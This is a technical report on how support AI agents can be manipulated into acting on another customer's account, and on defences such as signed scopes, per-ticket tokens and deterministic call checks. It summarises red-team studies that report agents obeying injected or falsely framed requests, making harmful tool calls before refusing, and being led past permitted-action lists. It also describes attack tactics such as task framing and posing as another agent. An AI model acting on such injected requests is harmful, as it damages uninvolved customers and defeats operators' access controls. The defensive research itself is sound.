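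AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, counts attempted attacks as successes in some of its tasks, even if they are blocked. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 4,745 attacked runs under one of its protective policies, of which AgentDojo scored 69 as successful attacks. In 23 of these, the policy had denied every call the attacker wanted, and in the other 46, the agent had only recommended the attacker's business in its reply. The attempt rate is still the useful number for a vendor deciding how far to trust the model's judgement.

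### Cancelling another customer's orders

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of Alder's attack in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built simulated copies of more than 50 services and attacked agents working in them. In the customer-service part, the agent can issue refunds and change orders without human approval. In one category of attack, cross-customer abuse, the attacker signs in as one customer and asks the agent to act on another's account, for example by cancelling orders or subscriptions. Cancelling a subscription is a revocation, but the published rates combine it with refunds, returns and edited case records. The rates count completed changes, which a program checks by inspecting the simulated system afterwards.

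When the attacker simply stated the goal, none of the agents carried it out. The researchers then had an automated attacker refine each attack against GPT-5.1 for up to ten rounds, stopping when it worked, and replayed the finished attacks against other models. In some attacks the signed-in customer was the attacker, while in others the customer was honest and the attacker's text was in records or tool descriptions that the agent read.

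| Model | Agent software | Attacker is the customer | Attacker's text is in other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 84.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 94.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 73.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agents SDK | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 31.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0% | 0% |
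| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 31.6% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 19 cases in which the customer was the attacker and only six in which the text was elsewhere, so the 100% for GPT-5.4 is probably six out of six.

Of the two models that score 0% throughout a row, Opus 4.6 resisted the attacks, whereas GPT-OSS-120B rarely refused anything in the customer-service tests and often couldn't carry out the attacker's task. Opus 4.6 also did worse in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a vendor can't assume a model's score in one product will hold in another.

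How well an agent serves honest customers doesn't indicate how well it resists attacks either. GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's software and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code both completed about 91% of ordinary customer-service tasks. But across all six categories of customer-service attack, refined attacks by the customer succeeded 70.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 1.3% of the time against Opus 4.6.

The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on GPT-5.1, which probably inflates the rates for its close relatives. Nobody refined an attack against Opus 4.6, so its success rates of zero may understate its vulnerability. Some attackers could plant text in the company's records or tool descriptions as well as write to the agent. Across all customer-service categories and agents, attacks through the customer's message alone succeeded an average of 30.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% when the attacker had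 also planted text in records. Alder can write anything in its own tickets, but it can't change the vendor's tool descriptions.

Attackers benefit from asking for something small. When the customer was the attacker, attacks that asked for mass cancellations or similar destruction succeeded at most 21.1% of the time. A request to remove one supposedly duplicate user looks far more like ordinary support work.

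Chen and colleagues also found that agents running on OpenAI's and Google's software frequently made the harmful tool call first and refused afterwards. In one case, the agent added prohibited text to a customer's record and then told the requester that it couldn't help. The researchers suspect this happens because the software lets the model issue several calls at once, before it has evaluated what each will do. A vendor that measured refusals by reading only the agent's replies would count this case as a refusal. If the call had been the revocation Alder requested, Birch's administrator would have been locked out before the agent refused.

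### A vendor's attempt to get an account blocked

Enkrypt AI, a security company that sells this kind of testing, published a demonstration with the same aim as Alder. It attacked a sample support bot that OpenAI publishes for developers. *Red Teaming OpenAI Help Center* (2025) reports that the testers got the bot to file a support ticket asking for someone else's account to be blocked. The post is evidence that the attack can work on a sample program, but it doesn't show that anyone's account was blocked or how many attempts the testers made, so we can't estimate from it how often the attack succeeds.

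Filing the ticket could still help Alder, because a request that the vendor's own agent filed may look more trustworthy to the next person or agent who handles it.

The bot at first refused to send dismissal emails in other people's names, but it complied when the text appeared to come from another agent in the same system. The testers also asked OpenAI's live help centre which tools it had, and it returned a detailed list, including one for managing account deletion. Models sometimes invent such details, so the list may not have been accurate. Enkrypt AI found that knowing the exact tool names made its attacks on the sample bot more effective.

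### Skipping the identity check

If Alder poses as Birch's administrator, the vendor depends on the agent to verify the sender before acting. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested whether agents do this under pressure. They took 30 tasks from a simulated online shop, added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and gave it a tool for doing so. An attack succeeded if the agent took a sensitive action without authenticating the customer.

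The attacker, CRAFT, was a set of cooperating models. One analyzed the company's policy, others planned what to claim and what to leave out, and the last conducted the conversation. Each task ran four times.

| Agent's model | Success per try, ordinary user | Success per try, CRAFT | At least one success in four tries, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.7% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
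| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 18.3% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

The "ordinary user" was a model that made the same request without any strategy. The requests were legitimate apart from the missing check, so the test measures how often an agent fails to verify who someone is, not how often it acts on a stranger's account. It also has little bearing on the worked example, where Alder's employee logged in as herself.

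GPT-4o did much worse on the same researchers' airline tasks, where CRAFT succeeded in 70% of tries. The airline rules depend on facts about the booking, such as whether the customer bought insurance, and CRAFT lied about them. The shop's rule is probably easier to follow because an agent can satisfy it by calling one tool. The vendor's rule about Birch could resemble either kind. An agent can follow "look up the requester's role at this tenant" in a single step, but "remove duplicate accounts when they cause billing errors" would let Alder supply the facts.

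Later work lowered these rates by not relying on customers' unverified claims. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second model review each change against the policy and accept only values that a tool has confirmed. It blocked many changes that the agent had accepted based on an invented supervisor's approval. *PolicyGuide* (2026) extends the idea to the whole procedure and repeated the CRAFT attack with customers who lied about their eligibility. The attack succeeded in 20% of tries against an unaided agent, 12.5% with *PolicyGuard* and 8.7% with *PolicyGuide*, which would still be a high rate for cutting off another customer.

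### Requests framed as part of the task

Alder's ticket presents the removal as a step towards fixing a billing problem. Mellafe Zuvic measured the effect of this framing in a companion benchmark by requesting the same dangerous action either crudely or as something the task requires. The figures are counts of attempted calls, because the test software blocked every real effect.

With the task framing, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Both groups varied widely. GPT-4o mini attempted the call every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Mellafe Zuvic expects companies to use cheaper models for high-volume work such as support, so a ticket like Alder's would reach a model from the group that attempted the call more often. However, vendors rarely disclose which model they use.

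In separate runs that compared the two framings on the same models, the attempt rate rose from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7, from 0% to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B and from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large. In Spanish, however, the framing lowered the rate from 24% to 4% for Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, although the test used a compressed version of the model without its usual way of calling tools. The threefold gap between cheap and flagship models is only a rough estimate, because one researcher wrote all the scenarios, each is a single exchange, and the group means have no confidence intervals.

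Other researchers have found the same weakness in attacks that leak data. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), GPT-4o leaked nothing under ten basic kinds of injection, some plainly worded and others hidden or encoded, but it leaked the same secret when the text described it as a field that the task needed. One innocent name for that field worked in 10 of 10 runs, while names that openly referred to a credential worked in none of 20. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives matched examples in which a model recognised a text that tried to replace its task, but carried out the same action when it looked like a minor step in a workflow. The paper cautions that such pairs don't show that the framing is enough to succeed in any given case.

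### What training and prompt rules add

Developers train models to put the operator's instructions above text from other people, but some models resist these attacks much better than others. Across all of Chen and colleagues' customer-service categories, refined attacks by the customer in Claude Code succeeded 27.6% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the more capable Opus 4.6.

Training can also make a model ignore text that it should use. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid obeying an embedded instruction by processing it as data or by ignoring it, and that most tests score both as secure. Their *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured both. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed embedded instructions in 30.7% of cases and wrongly ignored the text in 22.7%. A defence called ASIDE, which makes a model represent instructions and data differently,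 cut the share of cases in which Gemma 3 27B obeyed from 27.3% to 5.7%, but raised the share in which it ignored the text from 8.4% to 24.7%.

This trade-off is awkward for support because almost every ticket is a request. An agent that learned to distrust requests would turn away Birch's administrator as well as Alder. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-facing agents against conversational attacks, therefore also includes legitimate customers and counts a failure whenever the agent hands one of them to a human instead of finishing the job.

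Rules in the prompt are cheaper than training, because the vendor can write them itself. Nakash and colleagues tried three versions:

- Telling the model that the policy outranks the customer's requests did little.
- Repeating the whole policy before each reply helped.
- Repeating only the parts relevant to the request helped most.

However, the advantage against CRAFT shrank with repeated tries. Averaged over five models, even the best rule let at least one attack through within four tries in more than 80% of cases.

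Vendors can also add filters. VentureBeat reports that two Meta filters, a classifier and an auditing model, together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. According to Chen and colleagues, AgentDojo's attacks are public and mostly append an openly malicious instruction to a tool's output. Unlike most of those attacks, Alder's ticket contains no openly malicious instruction.

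### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops existing attacks may do little against an attacker who knows about the defence. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) shows this with seven models and a test application called TicketOracle. Stricter instructions in the system prompt blocked every direct injection. The researchers then added wording to their indirect attack that tricked the model into bypassing the application's list of permitted actions.

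CRAFT adapts within a conversation but doesn't learn from one conversation to the next. A false claim that the agent rejected at first often succeeded when the attacker mentioned it again later in passing. A firm refusal usually ended the attack. That would be a minor setback for Alder, which could open a new ticket with an agent that has no memory of the old one.

An agent can also refuse to change an account and still help the caller succeed next time. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), simulated callers tried to talk eleven voice agents into breaking their rules. The agents passed all 33 calls in which the caller claimed that a branch manager had waived the checks, and 29 of 33 in which the caller claimed to have completed them already. They passed only 13 of 33 calls in which the caller tried to find out which identity detail was wrong, and 11 of 33 in which the caller failed verification repeatedly.

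A check in ordinary software is harder for a persistent attacker to get past. Mellafe Zuvic ran an attacking model against his ScopeGate program for 40 rounds and told the model why each request was denied. None of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. The model could change its wording, but not the list that the program checked.

### What a small chance adds up to

Suppose the vendor has chosen a good model and each of Alder's tickets has only a 1% chance of success. If `p` is the chance per ticket and Alder sends `n` tickets, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

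`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each ticket independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18% for 20 tickets and 63% for 100. One is enough, because Birch's administrator stays locked out until somebody notices. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) makes a related point about accidents. It leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the rest.

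The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but they aren't if Alder keeps sending the same ticket. In Nakash and colleagues' shop tasks, CRAFT succeeded against Qwen2.5 in 31.7% of tries. Independent tries at that rate would produce at least one success in four about 78% of the time, but the actual figure was 46.7%, because CRAFT succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and failed in all four runs on others. Alder can reduce the advantage this gives the vendor by changing its story each time. The vendor can regain some of it by suspending Alder's use of the agent after an attempt on another tenant, as long as its software records attempts that the model refused.

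Similar arithmetic limits what the vendor can learn from its own tests. If it attacks its agent 30 times and the agent refuses every time, the usual 95% standard still can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10%, because attacks that succeed 9.5% of the time would all fail in about 5% of such tests (`0.905^30` is about 0.05). For Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the same calculation allows a rate of up to about 15% where the customer was the attacker and 39% where the text was elsewhere, assuming 19 and six cases respectively.

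The vendor would need 299 trials without a success to rule out a rate above 1%. A rate of 1% would still give Alder its 18% chance over 20 tickets. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. The trials also have to resemble what a determined attacker would send, and the vendor has to repeat them whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

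## Removing the choice of customer from the tool call

The vendor can avoid relying on the model's refusals by removing the `tenant_id` argument from the tool. The model then can't name Birch in a tool call, however persuasive Alder's ticket is, and the software identifies the customer from the requester's login.

Baig and colleagues developed this defence for a hotel-management service whose agent answers questions using a database that many hotels share. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the service.

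### Why the usual check fails for an agent

Many shared services let the calling program specify the tenant. Suppose a manager runs hotels 12 and 15. When she opens the page for hotel 12, the program requests that hotel's reservations, and the service checks that she is allowed to access it before returning them.

This is sound for an ordinary program because its code determines which hotel it requests. To make it request hotel 15, someone would have to change the code or steal the manager's login. An agent, however, chooses the hotel number based on everything in its context. If a supplier's PDF contains a request for a comparison with hotel 15, the agent may request that hotel's reservations. Because the manager may see both hotels, the service returns records she never asked for. Nothing has malfunctioned, so Baig and colleagues put the fault in the design.

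They call such an agent a stochastic deputy, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy in which chance affects what the deputy does. An agent is one if three things are true:

1. It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it chooses which part of that authority to use.
2. The same input can lead to different choices, and nothing proves that a choice matches what the requester is entitled to.
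3. Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so anyone who can put text in front of it can compete with the person it serves.

The third condition means the vendor can't rely on the agent to check whose authority it is using, because hostile text can influence that check too. The second means the vendor can't certify the agent by testing it.

The vendor's support agent meets all three conditions. Baig and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls every tool call the model makes, and require the rest of the system to keep tenants apart anyway. They also assume the attacker can't forge the login service's signatures, run code on the server or obtain the database's own login.

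### How far one ticket can reach

If a service lets the model name the tenant, the damage that one injection can do depends on the credential behind the agent:

`Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) for every tenant t in E(p)`

Here `p` is the person or program whose credential the agent uses, `E(p)` is the set of tenants that credential covers, and `Rows(t)` is tenant `t`'s data. An attacker who steers the agent can reach every tenant in `E(p)`, even if the ticket concerns only one.

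For revocation, `Rows(t)` becomes the logins, keys and workspaces that the credential can remove. Suppose Alder's vendor has 5,000 customers and no other safeguards. The table shows when hostile text could make the agent disable a login at Birch.

| Credential behind the agent | Tenants covered | Can hostile text reach Birch? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's service credential | 5,000 | Yes, from any customer's ticket |
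| A technician at Quill, the reseller | 40 | Yes, from any ticket he sends |
| An Alder employee | 1 | No |
| Birch's administrator | 1 | Yes, from a ticket she sends |

The first row is the worked example. Checking the `tenant_id` achieves nothing if the software compares it with the service credential, which covers every tenant. Comparing it with the Alder employee's own rights would stop her, and so would removing the argument. Removing it also means that developers don't have to remember to include the comparison when they add a new tool.

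### Five rules for the software

Baig and colleagues set out five invariants, which are properties that the system must keep whatever the model does:

1. No tool has an argument that selects a tenant.
2. The scope comes only from a signed credential.
3. A layer below the tools applies the scope, so a tool can't leave it out.
4. The scope covers every record that a request touches, including those it reaches through another record.
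5. All results pass through one function that masks personal data.

The second rule depends on digital signatures. When a user logs in, the login service uses a private key to sign a list of the tenants she may act on. Other software can verify the signature with a public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the list. The server ignores identity claims from anywhere else in the request.

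The server still has to read the list correctly. During development, the company found that its software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. The software now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

The third rule has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the database itself refuses any query that bypasses the scope. In the weak version, all queries pass through one program that adds the scope, but that program's database login can read everything. The company's live service uses the weak version. The team tried the strong version only on a local copy because changing the live database needs formal approval.

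The fourth rule addresses an easily missed leak. Hotels share a guest registry, so a reservation at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst case the team found, 15.72% of the links between two tables crossed from one tenant to another. A query limited to one hotel's reservations would still have returned names and phone numbers from other hotels' guest records.

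### Rewriting the revocation tool

The vendor's tool is `revoke_access(tenant_id, user_id, reason)`. Deleting `tenant_id` is not enough if user IDs are unique across the whole service, because the ID of Birch's administrator would still identify Birch. Okta's deactivation step has this problem because it needs only a user ID.

The rewritten tool could be `revoke_access(member, reason)`, where `member` is an entry from a list of the requester's own colleagues. When the model calls it, the software would do the following:

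1. It checks the signature on the requester's credential and reads the tenant from it.
2. It looks for the member within that tenant only, and returns an error if there is no match.
3. It passes the order to the account system with a credential limited to the same tenant.
4. The account system applies the tenant limit again before it changes anything.

The credential stays in the surrounding software, and the model never sees it.

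Suppose Alder's employee now sends the same ticket and the agent believes all of it. The directory search returns only Alder's staff. If the agent enters the email address of Birch's administrator as the member, the software looks for that address among Alder's members and finds no match, so she can still log in.

The fourth invariant matters for revocation too. Suppose Alder's administrator asks the agent to remove the freelance bookkeeper, who uses one login at both Alder and Birch. The request is legitimate and the scope is correct, but if the tool disables the login, she also loses access to Birch. The tool should end her membership of Alder and leave the login active.

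The fifth rule does little against revocation, though it can make it harder for Alder to collect the names and addresses of Birch's staff.

Developers can already build such a tool. LangChain, one of the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited, warns in its guide that letting the model control the user ID may be a security risk. The guide shows how to hide such an argument from the model and have the application fill it in.

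*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated billing line for an electricity company that works this way. The voice agent asks callers for an account number, a name and one further detail, such as a postcode. The account tools don't work until these match, and afterwards they use the verified account whatever the model writes. When a check fails, the agent learns how many attempts remain but not which detail was wrong, which makes it harder for a caller to guess the details one by one.

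Agents respected the access restriction in 99.0% of the graded calls, but made the required account changes correctly in only 54.8%. Meyer and colleagues didn't test a version in which agents could choose the account, so the results don't show whether removing that choice made agents worse at their work. The callers were ordinary customers, some of them angry, so the test didn't measure resistance to attack.

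### The 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested what removing the argument achieves. In each trial, an agent worked for someone entitled to three hotels who was dealing with only one of them. The agent could use one of three versions of the tools:

- The first had a hotel argument, and the server checked that the person was entitled to the hotel named.
- The second had no hotel argument, and the server took the hotel from the session.
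- The third was the same as the first, with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any text that asked for it.

The researchers tested eight models from five companies with several kinds of request. In one, a plausible pretext, the user said she was preparing a comparison between properties and wanted the same figures for another hotel. Another was a fake order written to look like a privileged system message, and a third was an order hidden in a guest's note that the tool returned. Three more trials were controls with a harmless request. The researchers judged each trial from the server's log because an agent's own account of what it did could be wrong.

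With the checked hotel argument, the models differed greatly. The table shows how many trials ended with the agent retrieving another hotel's data.

| Model | Plausible pretext | Fake system order | Order in a guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
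| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Agents that received the pretext tried to reach another hotel in 26 of 41 trials, and the server granted all 26 requests. Claude Opus 5 refused every blatant order but complied with every polite one. Some agents raised a concern about authorization but supplied the figures anyway.

These 26 cases are not all clearly harmful. The user was entitled to the other hotel's data, and an honest manager might well want the comparison. The server could not distinguish a request the user wanted from one prompted by somebody else's text. A version without the argument would also block the honest manager, who would have to open a separate session for the second hotel.

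With the hotel argument removed from the tool call, no call that named another hotel succeeded in the 56 pretext trials. At least 24 agents tried, including all 13 that ran on Gemini. The number may be higher, because in some trials the connection gave the agent no way to make an attempt that the log would show. In 12 of the 56 trials, agents still bypassed the interface because the test system left the scope writable. Signing the scope would fix this.

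The company's live service does sign it. The server rejected all seven requests that the team sent with missing, altered or invalid credentials. One of these credentials included a wider set of hotels than the login service had signed for. The team did not create a valid credential to confirm that the server accepts one. As Safin and colleagues found, signing also protects nothing once an attacker has the key.

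The standing instruction also worked, with no leaks in 33 pretext trials. But 15 of those trials used GPT-5.6, which had refused the same request without the instruction, so the evidence that it helps comes from Claude Opus 5, which went from 18 leaks in 18 trials to none in 18. Even so, 18 trials can't rule out a failure rate of about 15%. The researchers did not try the instruction on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the models that most often obeyed fake orders.

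Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials that used blatant orders against the second and third versions of the tools, and they take this as a sign that the interface holds against such orders. This is weak evidence, because all 108 trials used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, which had obeyed none of these orders even when the tools had a hotel argument. The better reason for confidence in the second version is that it has no hotel argument, so the model can't pass a hostile value in it.

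### From reading to revoking

The experiment measured reads in one company's system, and no agent removed anyone's access. The argument about the interface still applies to revocation, since a model that can't name a tenant can't do so for any purpose. The rates at which agents tried to reach another tenant may differ, because a model might hesitate more before disabling a login than before fetching a figure, or less if the ticket presents the removal as protective.

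Limits may be harder to enforce below the tools when the action is revocation. The hotel service could apply its limit in its own database, but a software vendor often keeps its customers' logins with an outside provider such as Okta, where a filter on the vendor's database has no effect. If the vendor's key for that provider can disable any login, a program between the agent and the provider has to hold the key and apply the limit. That would be the weak version of the third rule, because anything that bypasses the program can reach every tenant.

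A mistaken read and a mistaken revocation also have different consequences. The hotel software refuses a user's whole credential if an entry in their list of tenants is malformed. The team wanted faults to be visible, and quietly skipping the entry would look like an ordinary malfunction. They made an exception after a misplaced group membership locked a real person out of hotels they were entitled to access. A vendor that copies these rules should expect strict credential handling to sometimes cut off an honest customer even without an attack.

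### People who manage several customers

Taking the tenant from a signed credential is enough to identify the customer when the user is an Alder employee, whose credential covers only Alder. It isn't enough for the technician at Quill, whose credential covers the forty caterers he looks after. If Alder sends him a quote with hidden instructions and he attaches it to a ticket about another caterer, those instructions could target Birch, because his credential covers Birch too.

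Baig and colleagues' formal goal does not protect Birch here. It requires that a session return data only from tenants the credential covers, the same set as in the reach formula. The first version of the hotel tools already met that goal, since each of the 26 requests concerned a hotel the user was entitled to. The second version protected the other hotels by fixing the session to one hotel. The researchers acknowledge that their goal doesn't confine an agent to the tenant intended for a session.

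Quill's technician should therefore choose the caterer before the agent reads anything, for example by opening the ticket from that caterer's page. The software then issues a credential for that caterer alone. Baig and colleagues also allow one tool to list the tenants the person may act on and the agent to select one. The server checks the selection, so the agent can't act on a tenant outside the forty. But it can still choose Birch when the technician meant another caterer, so the original weakness remains on a smaller scale.

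The technician needs the wide credential for a job that covers all forty caterers, such as removing a departed Quill employee from each. The vendor can give him a form that does this without a model.

Queries made with wide credentials were also slow in the hotel system. A typical query took about one second when the credential covered ten tenants and about ten seconds when it covered fifteen, because the database switched to a less efficient search. The team traced this to a missing index, so another system might not have the problem.

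### A credential for each ticket

The vendor's agent has to help any customer who writes in, so its service credential covers all 5,000 customers. If the vendor removed the tenant argument but kept that credential, the software could not determine which customer to act on. The tenant has to be determined by who sent the ticket, so the vendor can issue a new credential for each ticket, limited to the sender's tenant.

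Surapani and colleagues recommend separating an agent's identity from its authority, which a service credential combines. The agent keeps a permanent identity that proves which program it is but gives it no authority over any customer. It receives authority only when a particular action needs it, after the system has checked the user, the policy and the requested call.

Token exchange is a standard way to do this. It builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on someone's behalf with limited rights. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can request security tokens from an authorization server, including tokens for acting on another party's behalf. According to South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an agent can use it to obtain a token with narrower permissions. For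 Alder's ticket, the exchange could work like this:

1. Alder's employee logs in, and the login service issues a signed token for her.
2. The ticketing software sends her token and the agent's own identity to the authorization server.
3. The authorization server checks what she may do at Alder and issues a new token for this ticket.
4. The ticketing software attaches the new token to each tool call the model makes.
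5. The account system accepts the token for Alder and refuses it for any other tenant.
6. The token expires when the ticket closes or after a short time, whichever comes first.

The new token would contain something like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alder's employee | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The support agent | Which program is acting |
| Tenant | Alder | The only customer it may affect |
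| Permitted action | End a colleague's sessions | What she may order |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | How long the authority lasts |

South stresses that this differs from impersonation, in which the agent uses the person's login and services can't tell the agent from the person. With both names in the token, an investigator can see who asked for a change without matching the log against tickets. South treats such arrangements as unfinished work, and services don't yet record them uniformly. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft by an independent author, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards lack a consistent format for recording who is acting for whom across different types of token.

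### What per-ticket credentials leave open

The arrangement fails if the model can choose whose token to request. Suppose a developer gives the agent a `get_token(tenant_id)` tool so it can handle any ticket. Text in Alder's ticket can then cause the agent to request a Birch token, and every later check will pass. The ticketing software therefore has to request the token before the model reads the ticket, using only the login record.

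Email tickets don't come with a login token. The vendor can send a code to an address on file and issue a token once the sender enters the code. If the sender can't prove who they are, the agent should get no token and answer only general questions. An attacker who passes this check as Birch's administrator will receive a correctly signed Birch token.

A token may also permit more than the ticket needs. OAuth permissions usually name an operation but not its target. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a permission that lets an agent make transfers but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. A token for disabling Alder's users would likewise let the agent disable all of them, even if the ticket concerned only one. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can include the target in the permission. *Beyond OAuth* objects that each call would then need its own permission, which amounts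 to asking the user to confirm every step. That objection is weak for revocation, because a customer rarely removes anyone and can reasonably confirm each removal.

A ticket may stay open for days, but the token is meant to last minutes. If the software renews it automatically, the agent may still be working on Thursday for an employee whom Alder dismissed on Monday. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the task is finished, and that a call that was proper as the first step of a task may not be proper as the fiftieth. The software should look up her role again at each renewal and before any revocation.

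Cancelling a token early is harder than letting it expire. South calls early cancellation largely unsolved where one agent has passed narrower tokens to others without contacting the issuer, because nothing reliably carries the cancellation down the chain. The paper suggests limiting how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. An agent that misuses a token valid for one removal can't empty a workspace with it.

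Someone may also copy a token, and ordinary tokens work for whoever holds them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticizes the typical practice of giving agents such secrets with broad permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a stronger type of token that requires the holder to sign each request with a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. This doesn't prevent the agent from misusing its own token.

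Separate credentials also slow the system down, and a vendor may undo the separation to save time. Programs usually keep database connections open and reuse them, but a connection that still carries Birch's scope could serve Alder's next ticket. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for each request. They had assumed the delay would be negligible but measured it at 638 milliseconds, compared with about 30 for a typical query. Part of the delay came from the private network they tested over. They now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the scope each time, although a failed reset would expose one customer's data to another without any error message.

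Some tickets have more than one requester. Alder and Birch might cater a wedding together and write to the vendor in a shared email thread. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions. Giving the agent both companies' tokens would let Alder's messages affect Birch's account. Limiting it to actions both companies are allowed to take would leave it unable to change either account. The vendor would do better to open a separate ticket for each company.

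Alder's best remaining route is the PDF that a Birch employee attaches in good faith. If the employee is an administrator, her token covers Birch and permits the removal that Alder requests in the PDF, so neither removing the customer argument nor signing the scope will stop it.

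## Checking, delaying and undoing a revocation

Alder's PDF can reach an agent whose token covers Birch, and some agents can't be limited to one customer. The vendor's abuse team might use an agent that suspends anyone who sends fraudulent invoices, and its billing team one that suspends anyone who stops paying. For agents like these, the vendor needs ordinary software that checks each revocation before it runs, and ways to delay or reverse a revocation that should not have passed.

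### Choosing tools and checking calls

Mellafe Zuvic uses the term capability gating for deciding which tools an agent has. A developer does this once, when setting up the agent. For instance, the billing agent gets `suspend_workspace`, and the agent that answers invoice questions doesn't. Per-call authorization happens every time the model writes a call, and it depends on the values in the call. Capability gating alone would let a billing agent with `suspend_workspace` suspend Birch as easily as a customer that owes six months' fees.

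His audit of agent frameworks found no per-call check on argument values by default. It also traced what each framework does with a call:

- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by the name the model wrote, check the shape of the arguments and run it. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but that code can't be relied on to veto it. They can also add a step for human approval, which is off by default.
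- LlamaIndex checks that a tool of that name exists. If it doesn't, the model gets an error message and nobody gets a security alert, so an agent could try one forbidden tool after another unnoticed.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit has a list of permitted actions and a restricted key. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose.

Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public code. He didn't attack a live service or see inside Stripe's remote server, and he doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability. A developer can close the gap by writing the missing check. The risk is that a vendor mistakes the frameworks' existing checks for authorization.

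### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate, his own checking program, sits between the model and the tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. A call has to pass these stages in order:

1. Scope: the tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Authorization: each restricted argument must have a value that the operator has approved.
3. Money ceiling: a payment must be a real number between zero and a limit.
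4. Idempotency: a call that changes something must come with a key from trusted software that identifies the request, which limits repeats.
5. Default deny: only a call that has passed everything runs, and any error counts as a refusal.

To handle revocations, the authorization stage has to load a list of approved targets for each ticket, based on the requester's login. Payouts can use one short list for everyone, such as the merchant's own account. A fixed list doesn't work for revocations, because Birch's owner can properly ask to revoke the access of Birch's administrator, but Alder can't. If the vendor approved all 5,000 customers as targets, Alder's call would pass.

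The other stages are easier to adapt. The money ceiling could become a limit on how many users one call may remove. The idempotency key prevents a delayed retry from suspending a user again after Birch's owner has suspended and restored her.

In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which used tricks such as invisible characters and lookalike letters. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from the attacking model that learned from ScopeGate's refusals, and allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate test.

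A program like this gives the same answer to the same input, so each of the 48 attempts needs only one run, but the result doesn't cover tricks outside those 48. The same 48 tests exposed a bug in an earlier version, so the result of zero comes from a program already fixed to pass them. The bug involved NaN ("not a number"), a special value that stands for an invalid result. Every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refused amounts greater than the ceiling let NaN through. A revocation check could fail in a similar way if neither the ticket nor an old account has a tenant on record. A careless comparison would treat the two blanks as a match and allow the call.

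The 29 attempts came from one attacking model, and even for that model they are too few to rule out a success rate of nearly 10%. Ten harmless calls are even weaker evidence about wrongful refusals, because a program that wrongly refused a quarter of honest requests would still handle all ten correctly about 6% of the time. A vendor can learn more by running last year's genuine revocation requests through its policy before turning it on.

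### A policy for revocations

For each revocation that the model proposes, the vendor's software could follow these steps:

1. Read the requester's identity and tenant from the login record. If there is no login record, refuse.
2. Look up the user, key or workspace in the account database and read which tenant owns it.
3. Compare the two tenants. If they differ, look for a delegation that the owning tenant has accepted. If there is none, refuse.
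4. Look up the requester's role at the owning tenant. If the role doesn't permit this kind of revocation, refuse.
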